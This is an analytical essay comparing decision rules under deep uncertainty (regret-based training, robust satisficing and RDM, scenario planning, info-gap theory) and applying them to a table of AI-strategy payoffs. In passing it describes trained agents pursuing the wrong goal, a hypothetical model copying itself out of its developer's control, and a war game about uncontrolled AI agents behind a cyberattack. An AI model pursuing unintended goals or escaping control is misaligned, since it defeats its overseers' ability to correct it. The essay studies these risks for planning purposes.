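Standard training maximises the average reward, so a mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze loses little if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. Regret-based training adds an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse's score falls furthest below the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system close enough to the minimax regret target must do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available mazes. They also prove that a system equally close to the expected-value target may pursue the wrong goal if the mazes that would expose the error are rare enough.

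Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In two of three simulated environments, standard training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the maze with the cheese in the corner. An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret could fail, because it might concentrate on mazes where even a perfect mouse would score badly. Maximin has the same weakness in a disaster scenario.

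Regret-based training did worse than standard training in one case, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. The adversary estimated the best possible score in each maze from the highest score the mouse had ever achieved there. The mouse seldom did well by chance in the revealing mazes, so these estimates were too low. When the researchers calculated the best scores exactly, the same method worked well even if only 1 in 100,000 training mazes was revealing. Similarly, if nobody has thought of the best response to early AI with hard alignment, a strategist will underestimate every option's regret in that scenario.

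## Do well enough in as many futures as possible: robust satisficing and RDM

Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret each score an option by one or two extreme numbers. A planner using robust satisficing instead decides what result would be good enough and chooses the option that achieves it in the most scenarios. This rule is closely associated with Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method RAND researchers developed around 2000 for testing plans against many simulated futures, but a planner can use either without the other.

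### From Simon's search to a rule for policy

Satisficing began as a way to save effort. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon described it in 1955. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Someone buying an apple might want one that is ripe, unblemished and under three dollars a pound, and stop looking once they find it. There may be a better apple, but looking for it isn't worth the time.

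That reasoning does not apply when a planner is comparing finished policies, because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, there is no search to cut short. They think robust satisficing more closely resembles the philosopher Michael Slote's view that people may reasonably settle for less than the best even when getting the best takes no more effort. For example, someone could accept a good price for their house while knowing they could just as easily get a higher one. This would be an odd way to run a government, but robust satisficing need not go so far. A planner can require policies to do well enough in many futures, then use other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among those that meet the requirement equally well.

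Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the rule for long-term policy in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They called a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. They also wanted it to perform reasonably well under different measures of value, so that people who disagree about what matters could still support it. They accept that analysts should look for the best strategy when risks are well defined, but recommend robustness for deep uncertainty.

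RDM is a procedure for setting up and exploring a decision, and its users can apply any decision rule at the end. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that it "does not determine the best strategy" and instead reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about. But in 2002 Lempert had written that robustness and satisficing are "particularly appropriate" criteria under deep uncertainty. Someone could reject that claim about how to choose and still find RDM very useful.

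### Counting scenarios in the example

To apply the rule to the example table, the planner picks a minimum payoff and counts the scenarios in which each option reaches it. The planner can instead set a limit on regret and count the scenarios in which each option stays within it.

| Option | Payoff of at least 30 | Payoff of at least 50 | Payoff of at least 75 | Regret of at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
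| Near-term push | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Long-run build | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Split | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Slowdown | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Choice | Slowdown | Long-run build | Split | Split |

The three payoff thresholds produce three different choices. The slowdown wins outright when the threshold is above 15 and at most 30, the build when it is above 45 and at most 50, and the split when it is above 60 and at most 75. At every other threshold at least two options tie, and the push never wins outright. The build's win is especially fragile because the build scores exactly 50 when AI comes early and alignment is tractable, so a threshold of 51 would leave it tied with the push and the split.

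The count doesn't reflect how far a strategy falls short of the threshold. At a threshold of 50, the slowdown fails in two scenarios, by 20 points in one and 5 in the other. The build fails in only one, but by 45 points, and its payoff of 5 there is the lowest in the table. A planner who cared about the size of that failure would have to account for it separately.

A threshold can also remove a scenario from the decision. No option scores more than 30 when AI comes early and alignment is hard, so with any higher threshold they all fail there, and what is arguably the most worrying scenario for people cannot affect the choice. A limit on regret avoids this problem because in each scenario at least one option has zero regret. It also gives steadier results in this table, where the split wins with any limit of at least 15 but less than 40.

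Counting captures the improvement in the split (80, 15, 80 and 80) that left the Hurwicz score unchanged. The improved split would meet a threshold of 50 in three scenarios instead of two, enough to tie with the build. But the count gives every scenario equal weight, which critics regard as a way of bringing probabilities back in.

### RDM step by step

Most policy problems involve many more than four scenarios and four options. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) used an early version of RDM to study a long-running argument about climate policy. The stick is a carbon tax, which makes polluting technology more expensive for everyone, and the carrot is a subsidy that encourages people to adopt cleaner technology. Economists tend to regard subsidies as wasteful unless markets are failing in some way, and the study explored when a government should use both.

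According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert first simulated a varied population of energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and government policy, which in turn affected the users' later decisions. They then listed three options: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and a combination of the two.

Next they needed a set of futures. Some numbers in the model were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution, about 280 parts per million. Others were less certain. For example, they could say only that the parameter for the effect of energy costs on economic growth lay between 0 and 0.1. There were far too many possible combinations to simulate, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that could represent the rest.

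To make the results easier to interpret, they varied the five parameters that mattered most to the decision and held the others at their averages. They then measured every policy's regret in each resulting scenario. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technologies became much more productive as their use grew or people learned a lot about them by adopting them.

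They brought in probabilities only then, to map which ones would favour which policy rather than to estimate how likely each future was. The combination came out ahead when there was at least a moderate chance that climate change would do great damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy departed from the textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. A government might be able to say that neither chance was small even if it could not put a figure on either.

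The same method works on the example table. When the two forecasts are blended, the push has a higher expected value than the split only if the short-leaning forecast gets more than 90% of the weight, and the build does only if the long-leaning forecast gets more than about 72%. A planner who is sure that neither forecast deserves that much weight can choose the split without settling on a probability and still maximise expected value.

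The last step was to search the full range of possibilities for cases that contradicted the conclusions. Analysts who find such cases can design new policies or change the set of futures, then repeat the analysis.

### Finding where a plan fails

Later RDM studies added scenario discovery, which describes the conditions under which a plan fails. Helgeson explains it with a study of water supply in southern California by David Groves and Robert Lempert, who compared 24 combinations of new supply projects and efficiency measures. They started with the plan that did best under the state's demand forecast, then sampled 500 combinations of the demand model's 16 uncertain inputs. The plan counted as failing in any future where another plan was cheaper by more than a set amount.

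An algorithm then looked for simple descriptions of the futures in which the plan failed. It found two, using only three of the 16 inputs: population growth, the water people would save without any new policy, and the cost of efficiency measures. The plan paid for more water than people needed in the first group of futures, called "Soft Landing", and supplied too little in the second, called "Rapid Growth".

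These descriptions are memorable but rough. Together they covered 75% of the failures, and the plan actually succeeded in 39% of the simulated futures in "Rapid Growth". The software lets analysts trade accuracy for simplicity. Helgeson notes that the usual argument for simplicity is that people find it easier to think about two or three named scenarios than about a scatter of points in 16 dimensions.

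Once planners know where a plan fails, they can try to repair it. A related method, Adaptive Policymaking, adds signs to watch for and responses to prepare in advance. In Helgeson's example, the managers of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport might watch the emissions of the planes that use it, and raise landing fees for the dirtier ones if emissions grow by more than 10%. They might also try to attract other airlines now, in case KLM, the national carrier, moves its main hub to Paris.

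In the AI example, the split meets a threshold of 30 in every scenario except the one where AI comes early and alignment is hard, where it scores 15. A planner could reserve some of the budget for a campaign to slow AI development, and spend it only if signs of that scenario appeared. To pass in all four scenarios, the revised split would have to score 30 in that one, which is as much as the slowdown strategy scores. That would be hard to achieve with only part of the budget, though it might be possible if most of the value of slowing down comes from the last year or two. The signs would also have to appear early enough for the planner to act on them.

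Helgeson is concerned that this process favours whichever plan the analysts start with. They divide up the futures according to what matters to that plan, and the same division may work poorly for evaluating its rivals. The usual reply is that analysts can repeat the exercise starting from each plan in turn. But that produces several descriptions of the same decision, and decision theorists normally want a single description before anyone chooses.

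### Who decides what is good enough

RDM leaves the threshold to the people making the decision. This works well when they have a standard that others recognise. In an illustration based on Boston's reservoirs, which Helgeson also describes, researchers asked which changes in climate would push the system's reliability, its chance of fully meeting demand in a given year, below 95%. People can disagree about the 95% figure and still understand what a water shortage is.

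AI strategists have no comparable standard. An adviser who wanted the slowdown could argue for a threshold of 30, and one who wanted the long-run build could argue for 50. Both could sound reasonable without saying anything about timelines or alignment. Thorstad observes in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that one person can settle on an aspiration level fairly easily, but a varied group may struggle to agree even on which goods the level should cover. RDM's supporters hope it will help people who cannot agree on probabilities, but those people may end up disagreeing about the threshold instead.

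A threshold is easiest to defend when it marks a real change in how bad outcomes are. If scores below 30 meant the collapse of civilisation, the planner would have good reason to count the scenarios that score 30 or more, and much less reason to care about the difference between 50 and 75. Without such a change at 30, the threshold would be hard to justify, and the planner should show how the result changes across a range of thresholds.

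The threshold also has to cover the right period. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, points out that a 1% annual chance of existential catastrophe compounds to about 63% over a century. A plan that held the risk at 1% might look good enough every year and still probably end in catastrophe. The group therefore prefers plans that keep reducing the risk.

### The comparison with approval voting

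Even if planners can agree on a threshold, it is not obvious why they should use one. Robust optimising needs no threshold. For example, planners could pick the option that is the best available in the largest number of futures. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s, called the domain criterion, which RAND's researchers cite as an inspiration. It considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the scenarios and picks the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of those assignments.

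Mogensen and Thorstad defend the threshold by treating a set of forecasts as a committee and comparing the two rules to voting systems. Under the domain criterion, each member votes for the option it ranks first, as in most national elections. Under robust satisficing, each member votes for every option it finds acceptable, which is known as approval voting.

First-choice voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. A single mixed policy on the ballot would win, but two with slightly different subsidies may get 30% each and lose to the tax, which gets 40%. With approval voting, most people who like one mixed policy would vote for both, so the tax would not win through vote-splitting.

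The same thing can happen in the AI example. Suppose the committee's members are all the blends of the short-leaning and long-leaning forecasts, spread evenly between the two. The split has the highest expected value for about 62% of members, the build for 28% and the push for 10%. If the planner replaces the split with three slightly different versions, each the favourite of a third of its supporters, each version gets about 21% and the build wins with 28%. Now suppose members approve of any option with an expected value of at least 60. The split scores 60.5 under every forecast, so every member approves of it, and would approve of all three versions if they differed only slightly.

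This matters for policy because there is no natural way to count options. A planner can divide almost any strategy into a dozen versions that differ in budget or timing. Mogensen and Thorstad think a good rule should not depend on such arbitrary divisions, which they consider a strong reason to prefer a fixed threshold to Starr's rule.

They also object to rules that consider only the most extreme forecasts, because these rules ignore the moderate ones, much as the Hurwicz rule ignores the middle payoffs. If two tax policies do about equally well at both extremes but one does much better when markets fail moderately, counting the forecasts under which each policy meets the threshold shows the difference, provided that the better policy meets the threshold in the moderate cases and the other does not.

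But approval voting is also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. If the committee required an expected value of 61 instead of 60, the split would go from unanimous approval to none. The build would then win with the approval of 24% of the members, even though most of the committee considers it worse than the split.

Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that even if approval voting is better than first-choice voting, it may not be the best system, and they see this as the strongest obstacle to their defence. Other systems don't use thresholds. One picks the option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. In the example, 90% of the committee prefers the split to the push, 72% prefers it to the build, and everyone prefers it to the slowdown, so the split wins without anyone having to say what is good enough. Such a winner does not always exist, but when it does, it is hard to see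 what the threshold adds.

### Why not define "good enough" by regret?

RDM studies usually define success by regret, as both the carbon and the water studies did. Lempert, Popper and Bankes gave the political reason that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives they had.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that this brings back the menu problem. Approval voting resists spoilers only if voters judge each option by a fixed standard, and a limit on regret isn't fixed because an option's regret depends on which other options are available. In the example, with a regret limit of 40, the build, the split and the slowdown all pass in every scenario. If the planner adds the emergency halt, the build and the split fail when AI comes early and alignment is hard, so the slowdown becomes the only winner.

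The problem is smaller than it was for minimax regret, because adding an option changes the number of scenarios in which a strategy fails less easily than it changes the strategy's maximum regret. With a limit of 20, the split stays ahead when the planner adds the halt or either of the long shots, since it fails in only one scenario in each case.

In their second objection, Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a catastrophe is bad by a standard that does not depend on what the alternatives were, and that policies against global catastrophes should use such a standard. Suppose the Earth became too hot for life and nothing could have prevented it. Every policy would have zero regret, yet no one would call the result satisfactory.

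This is convincing as an account of what a catastrophe is, but less convincing as advice about choosing. If every option leads to catastrophe in some scenario, a fixed threshold gives the planner no reason to prefer a less terrible one, as happens in the table with any threshold above 30. A planner could apply a fixed threshold first and then compare regret among the options that tie. Spoilers could still affect the second step, but they could not make an option win if it had failed the first.

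### Does it lead to better decisions?

One way to avoid these arguments is to ask whether people who use RDM do better. Lempert and his colleagues agreed in 2006 that this was an empirical question. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the evidence does not exist for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the policies will take decades or centuries to play out. For example, planners drew on such methods for the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which aims to protect London from flooding until the end of the century. Existing studies of RDM look at how people use the tools and what they think of them.

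Plenty of evidence shows that traditional forecasting does badly under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour RDM over other alternatives, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think that general knowledge of psychology can supply the missing evidence either. If we had good evidence about which decision methods work over the long run, they say, "we would not be so deeply uncertain". They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem right, though they leave room for indirect evidence.

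Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* instead treats RDM and similar methods as heuristics, meaning practical procedures for reaching decisions, and does not claim that they define which decision is right. Someone can believe that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value and still think that calculating expected values is a poor way to find it. For example, people who help their families out of love usually do more good than people who work out the benefits first, partly because calculating makes people cold.

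On this reading, some of RDM's apparent faults are ordinary features of a heuristic. RDM leaves out a lot of information; the water planners, for example, kept only three of 16 inputs. It also mixes the search for options with the choice between them, and gives detailed advice about building the model. Thorstad thinks RDM suits large institutions, which have the staff and computing power to run simulations, make decisions in groups, and face stakes high enough to justify the cost.

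He argues that maximising expected utility is often impractical. A full probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem would be enormously expensive, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. Adding detail can also make predictions worse if it fits noise in sparse data.

These are good reasons to use RDM, but much weaker reasons to use the counting rule. An institution could run the simulations, find where its plans fail, improve them, and then choose by expected value using its best guesses, as Broome would advise. Thorstad's defence is also in tension with his earlier paper with Mogensen. A heuristic is justified by its results, and he and Mogensen argued that nobody has the long-run results. This objection doesn't affect his points about cost and feasibility, but his claim that the methods often produce high-quality decisions needs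 more support when the decisions concern the next century.

### How far RDM has reached AI

AI governance looks like a natural use for RDM, and people in the AI safety community have proposed it more than once. They usually suggest simulating AI developers, regulators and the public as separate agents, generating tens of thousands of futures, and searching for combinations of policies that do well in most of them. One proposal is for a general model that think tanks could adapt to their own plans. The proposals describe what a model might contain, but none includes results from one.

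The rules for how the agents behave are missing. Robalino and Lempert could draw on decades of economic research about energy use, but nobody has comparable data on how a government would react to an AI system that could do most scientific research, or how a company would respond to a rival's breakthrough. Modellers could explore the consequences of their assumptions thoroughly by simulating ten thousand futures, but if those assumptions were wrong in the same way in every simulation, a policy could succeed in all of them and still fail in reality.

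Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning, a broader family of methods, as a complement to forecasting. It reviews others' work and runs no model of its own. In the simplest version of scenario planning, a planner combines three timelines (business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, or human-level AI in about five) with three levels of alignment difficulty, and thinks through a strategy for each of the nine cases. This works for up to about four to six uncertain factors.

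The number of cases grows quickly with each added factor. In a study of European competition law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield used five factors, which produced 486 combinations, so they considered each factor separately. Convergence Analysis points out that this misses interactions between factors. For example, someone might prefer later AI in general, but prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy.

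Kyle Kilian and colleagues went much further, with 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations. They surveyed experts on how likely the possibilities were and used a computer to group the answers into four scenarios. This is the closest method to RDM in the review, but its scenarios represent what experts expect, and Convergence Analysis says they are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. In RDM, analysts instead look for the futures in which a particular plan fails, whether or not experts expect them. A planner using Kilian and colleagues' scenarios would still have to test strategies against them.

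*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on RDM to criticise the safety policies of AI companies. These policies set out what a company will do if its own models reach certain capability levels, but they cover little of what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. For instance, if a model copied itself out of a company's control but failed to improve itself further, no one would know whose job it was to respond.

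Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

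He also gives a reason to agree on thresholds openly. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups of players could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough money. When they did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though everyone preferred the cooperative result. Companies that are unsure what level of AI risk the others would act on may hold back in the same way.

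The registry is a policy proposal that has not been tested in simulation, and Mengesha lists several ways it could fail. Organisations might file impressive plans that they could not carry out, or lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. Still, the registry could supply some of what an RDM study of AI lacks, because the filed plans would be evidence of how companies and governments intend to behave.

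RAND has so far approached advanced AI partly through games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The responses they favoured depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible with each other.

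The exercise identified a condition on which the right response depends, much as scenario discovery does, though four groups playing through one scenario cannot show how often a plan would fail across thousands of futures. Analysts building an RDM model of AI crises could include the time it takes to identify an attacker as an uncertain input, and test which response plans still work when the identification is late or wrong.

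## Allow for the largest error in the estimate: info-gap theory

Robust satisficing counts every future equally, however far-fetched. Info-gap theory also looks for options that do well enough, but it starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before an option might miss a required result. The "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineering professor at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory for engineering problems such as designing structures for loads that are hard to predict. His *Info-Gap Economics* (2008) lists later uses in monetary policy, forestry, the protection of rare species and the inspection of shipping containers.

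### Robustness and opportuneness

The planner needs a best estimate, a model that predicts each option's result, and a required result, r. The planner then defines nested sets of possible values around the estimate, each with a size h. The set at h = 0 contains only the estimate, and each larger set includes everything in the smaller ones and usually more. The planner doesn't have to say how large the real error is, or how likely any particular error is.

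An option's robustness is the largest h at which it is still guaranteed to achieve r. If R(c, u) is the result of option c when the truth is u, and U(h) is the set of size h, then

robustness of c = the largest h for which [min over u in U(h) of R(c, u)] ≥ r

The planner chooses the option with the greatest robustness.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) introduces this idea with a beam supported at both ends. Suppose engineers expect a uniform load of w per metre, but the real load at any point could differ from that by up to h. The worst case is an extra h along the whole beam. If L is the beam's length and M is the bending moment at which it fails, its robustness, the largest h it can withstand, is 8M/L² − w. A beam that can carry 10 units of load per metre when engineers expect 6 therefore has a robustness of 4.

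A beam that could carry exactly 6 units would pass on paper but have no robustness, because the smallest overload could break it. Ben-Haim makes the same point about any predicted result. A planner who requires exactly what the model predicts will fall short if the model is wrong at all in the unfavorable direction, so predictions are a poor basis for choosing when the model is unreliable. Requiring less increases robustness, and the planner has to decide how much of the predicted result to give up.

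An error in the estimate can also make the result better than expected. Opportuneness is the smallest h at which some much better result becomes possible, though not guaranteed, so a low value is good. Ben-Haim expects most people to care mainly about robustness and to use opportuneness as a supplement.

### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim often illustrates the theory with what he calls an innovation dilemma, a choice between a new option that looks better and a familiar one that people understand better. His *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019) points out that people have to decide before they gain a better understanding of the innovation.

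Ben-Haim's *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (2016) gives an engineering example. A drilled hole concentrates stress at its edge, and a designer must decide whether to polish it. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a predicted stress factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave small blemishes that greatly raise the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9 but makes that prediction more dependable. The unpolished hole is more robust if the design needs a factor below 3.3, while the polished hole is more robust if the design can tolerate a higher factor.

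Many choices about AI have this structure. A company that hands its safety research to AI systems may get far more done than with human researchers, but it knows less about how the work could go wrong. A government considering an untried treaty to slow AI development has a similar problem. *The Innovation Dilemma* (2017) applies the idea to national strategy, including whether to spend a limited budget on the ability to use force or on the ability to identify threats and targets.

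In each case the decision depends on how good a result the planner needs. A planner who needs an excellent result may have to accept the less familiar option, while one who needs only a tolerable result can often get it more safely from the familiar option.

### The example table

Suppose the planner's best estimate is the short-leaning forecast. A simple way to define errors is to let a share h of the probability go anywhere. At h = 0.2, 80% of the probability stays as the forecast has it, and the other 20% could fall on any scenario or mixture of scenarios. The worst case for an option is that all of it falls on the scenario where that option does worst, so

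worst-case expected value = (1 − h) × expected value + h × worst payoff

For the near-term push at h = 0.2, this is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 10 = 51.6. Setting the worst-case expected value equal to r and solving for h gives

robustness = (expected value − r) / (expected value − worst payoff)

This holds when r lies between the worst payoff and the expected value. If r is higher than the expected value, the option already fails on the best estimate, and the table below gives it a robustness of 0. If r is no higher than the worst payoff, no error in the forecast can make the option fail, so its robustness is 1.

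| Option | Expected value | Worst payoff | Robustness, r = 35 | Robustness, r = 45 | Robustness, r = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term push | 62 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Long-run build | 50 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Split | 60.5 | 15 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Slowdown | 48 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Choice | | | Slowdown | Split | Push |

The slowdown is the most robust option when r is below about 39.8, though the split ties with it when r is 15 or less. The split is most robust when r is between about 39.8 and 50, the push is most robust from 50 up to its expected value of 62, and the build is never the most robust.

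If the planner graphs each option's robustness against r, the lines cross at these points. The push starts with the highest expected value, but its guaranteed expected value falls by 5.2 points for each extra 0.1 of robustness, compared with 4.55 for the split and 1.8 for the slowdown. Ben-Haim proved in 2008 that, for a broad class of linear models, two such lines cross only when the option with the better predicted outcome is also more sensitive to error. Crossing lines therefore indicate an innovation dilemma, and info-gap gives no single ranking of the options until the planner chooses r.

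Only the slowdown's lead at r = 35 is large. At r = 45 the split can withstand misplacing 34% of the probability and the push 33%, and the gap at r = 55 is about as small. Ben-Haim (2010) leaves it to the planner to judge how much robustness is enough, and a planner could reasonably call the results at both r = 45 and r = 55 ties.

Choosing r is as hard here as choosing a threshold was for robust satisficing. But a graph of robustness shows how much robustness the planner would give up for each extra point of required result, so the planner can see the whole trade-off before choosing r. If the planner is hoping for an expected value of 70, the push is the most opportune option, because it could reach 70 if 29% of the probability were misplaced in its favour. The split would need 49% and the build 50%, and the slowdown could never reach 70.

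### Which errors to allow for

The results also depend on which parts of the forecast the planner doubts. Suppose the planner trusts the 70% chance that alignment is tractable and doubts only the timelines. A share h of the probability can then move between early and late, but not between tractable and hard. However wrong the timeline forecast is, the split's expected value cannot fall below 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 15 = 57, while the push's could fall to 45. The split therefore meets the requirement of r = 55 whatever the timeline error, but the push has a robustness of only 0.41. The planner should now choose the split, although the original error sets narrowly favoured the push.

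The planner might instead trust the forecast completely but worry that each payoff estimate is up to h points too high. An option's robustness is then its expected value minus r, so the push is the most robust option at every r it can meet. Info-gap and expected value always agree in this case.

The slowdown does well at low r because its payoffs vary little between scenarios, which doesn't mean that people understand those payoffs well. Nobody has yet negotiated and enforced a worldwide slowdown of AI, so its four payoffs may be the least reliable in the table. An analysis of the innovation dilemma would have to allow larger errors in them than in the payoffs of the push, which continues work that people already do. Info-gap can handle this, but the planner has to decide how much larger those errors could be, and different answers could easily reverse the choice.

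### Is it maximin under another name?

In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim described info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, disputes this. His *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) proves that info-gap's robustness model is a case of Wald's maximin.

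The proof treats the decision as a game. The planner chooses an option and a value of h, and then an opponent, Nature, chooses the most damaging error in the set of that size. The planner scores h if the option still achieves r and zero otherwise. A planner who maximises the worst score chooses the most robust option and sets h equal to its robustness. Sniedovich's *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011) repeats the result in a slightly different form and calls info-gap "a Maximin model in disguise".

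Ben-Haim replied in 2010 that info-gap and maximin cannot be identical, because they sometimes recommend different options. In the example, suppose the planner thinks up to 30% of the probability could be misplaced. The worst-case expected values at h = 0.3 are 46.4 for the push, 36.5 for the build, 46.85 for the split and 42.6 for the slowdown, so a planner using maximin would pick the split. A planner who needs 55 would still pick the push under info-gap, because it guarantees 55 against slightly larger errors than the split does, although no option guarantees 55 against errors as large as 30%.

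Sniedovich argues in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (2008) that comparisons like this one use the wrong maximin model. They fix h in advance, whereas in his model the planner chooses it. He argues that they therefore cannot show that info-gap differs from every maximin model.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by supposing that the planner had a suitable h in mind. But he denies that this makes the two equivalent for the planner, who cannot adjust their beliefs about h to get an acceptable answer.

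This is a fair distinction, and the graph of robustness makes it clearer. Both planners use the same lines on the graph, but one who fixes r compares how much error each option can withstand, while one who fixes h compares what each option guarantees. In the example, the planner who fixes h would choose the push for h below about 0.23, the split from there to 0.45, and the slowdown above that. Ben-Haim argues for fixing r because people often know what they need but seldom know how wrong they could be, since they understand the extremes of any uncertainty least. This is persuasive for a beam with a legal safety standard, but less so for AI strategy, where the required result is also in dispute and past forecasts give at least some idea of how large errors can be.

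The theorem also doesn't show that info-gap gives the same advice as maximin applied directly to the payoffs, which always picks the slowdown in the example. But within each set of errors, info-gap does give full weight to the worst possibility, as maximin does. The planner calculates the push's robustness by assuming that all the misplaced probability falls on late arrival with hard alignment, and the slowdown's by assuming that it all falls on early arrival with hard alignment. The calculation doesn't account for whether one of these errors is more plausible than the other.

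### Searching near a poor estimate

Sniedovich's second, more damaging criticism is that info-gap is meant for cases where the best estimate may be badly wrong, yet it judges options by what happens close to that estimate. Once an option fails at some h, nothing further from the estimate affects its robustness. Sniedovich proves that enlarging the total range of possibilities doesn't change the result, as long as the range already extends a little beyond the point where the most robust option fails. Sniedovich (2012) identifies info-gap's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", a standard measure of how far conditions can move from a given point before a requirement fails, and objects to using it for severe uncertainty.

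Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor dividing a budget between two assets. If the investor estimates their future values at 16 and 14 per unit and needs at least 10, the best info-gap plan puts 60% in the first asset. That plan meets the requirement for any pair of values within about 7.2 of the estimate. If the estimates were 20 and 20, the best plan would be an even division, which would meet the requirement within about 14.1 of the estimate. Sniedovich asks why the investor should prefer the plan based on the first estimate after admitting that this estimate is poor. He concludes that if the estimate is good enough to rely on, the uncertainty is not severe.

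Ben-Haim replied in 2010 that the analysis isn't local, because the sets of errors usually grow without limit. He grants that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision, but says the analysis measures how wrong the guess can be and never assumes that it is right.

Using growing sets does not answer Sniedovich's objection, because the calculation stops at the first failure. In the example, the long-leaning forecast is at h = 0.6 from the short-leaning one, the smallest h that allows the chance of early arrival with tractable alignment to fall from 0.5 to 0.2. At r = 55, info-gap picks the push, which meets the requirement only up to h = 0.13. The push fails under the long-leaning forecast, where its expected value is 47. The split has an expected value of 60.5 under both forecasts and every blend of them, so it meets the requirement under every forecast the planner takes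 seriously. Info-gap narrowly rejects the split because of how it would perform under a forecast that nobody holds.

The criticism matters much less when robustness is large. At r = 35 the slowdown can withstand an h of 0.72, a range that includes the long-leaning forecast. The planner can also check the result by repeating the analysis from another estimate. If the analysis starts from the long-leaning forecast, the slowdown is the most robust option for r below about 39.4, the split between 39.4 and 47.5, and the build above 47.5. The choice therefore barely depends on the starting estimate when r is below about 47, but at r = 55 it changes from the push to the build.

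Ben-Haim is right that "how wrong can we be?" is a useful question even about a poor estimate. It is important for an engineer to know, for example, that a design fails if the load is 5% above a rough guess. But a planner who finds that every option has low robustness should conclude that the estimate cannot support a choice at that r, rather than take whichever option comes out slightly ahead. Sniedovich first put both objections in writing in 2006 and repeated them in a review of a chapter by Ben-Haim (Sniedovich, 2022).

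### When robustness tracks the chance of success

A robustness of 0.34 is not a 34% probability. But Ben-Haim proves that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to achieve r, so a planner can maximise the probability of success without knowing that probability. He calls these results proxy theorems. If they applied widely, they would answer much of the criticism, because a planner would have a good reason to choose the more robust option even when the estimate was poor.

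The most general of these theorems, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, covers cases where the result depends on a single uncertain number, and raising that number always worsens the result or always improves it. Robustness and probability of success then rank two options the same way if and only if the error sets are "coherent" with the real probabilities. Roughly, this means that if switching options changes the real spread of the uncertain number, the error sets must reflect that change. If the choice affects neither the probabilities nor the error sets, coherence is automatic. One of Ben-Haim's examples is an animal that will die if it loses more than a certain amount of energy while foraging. When the theorem holds, an animal that forages robustly is more likely to survive, although it knows nothing about probabilities.

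*Info-Gap Economics* gives another theorem, for linear models of the economy with one-sided targets, such as keeping inflation below some level. The theorem often fails for two-sided targets, because a policy that makes an overshoot less likely tends to make an undershoot more likely. A regulator would have a two-sided target if it wanted AI development to be slow enough to control but fast enough to deliver its benefits.

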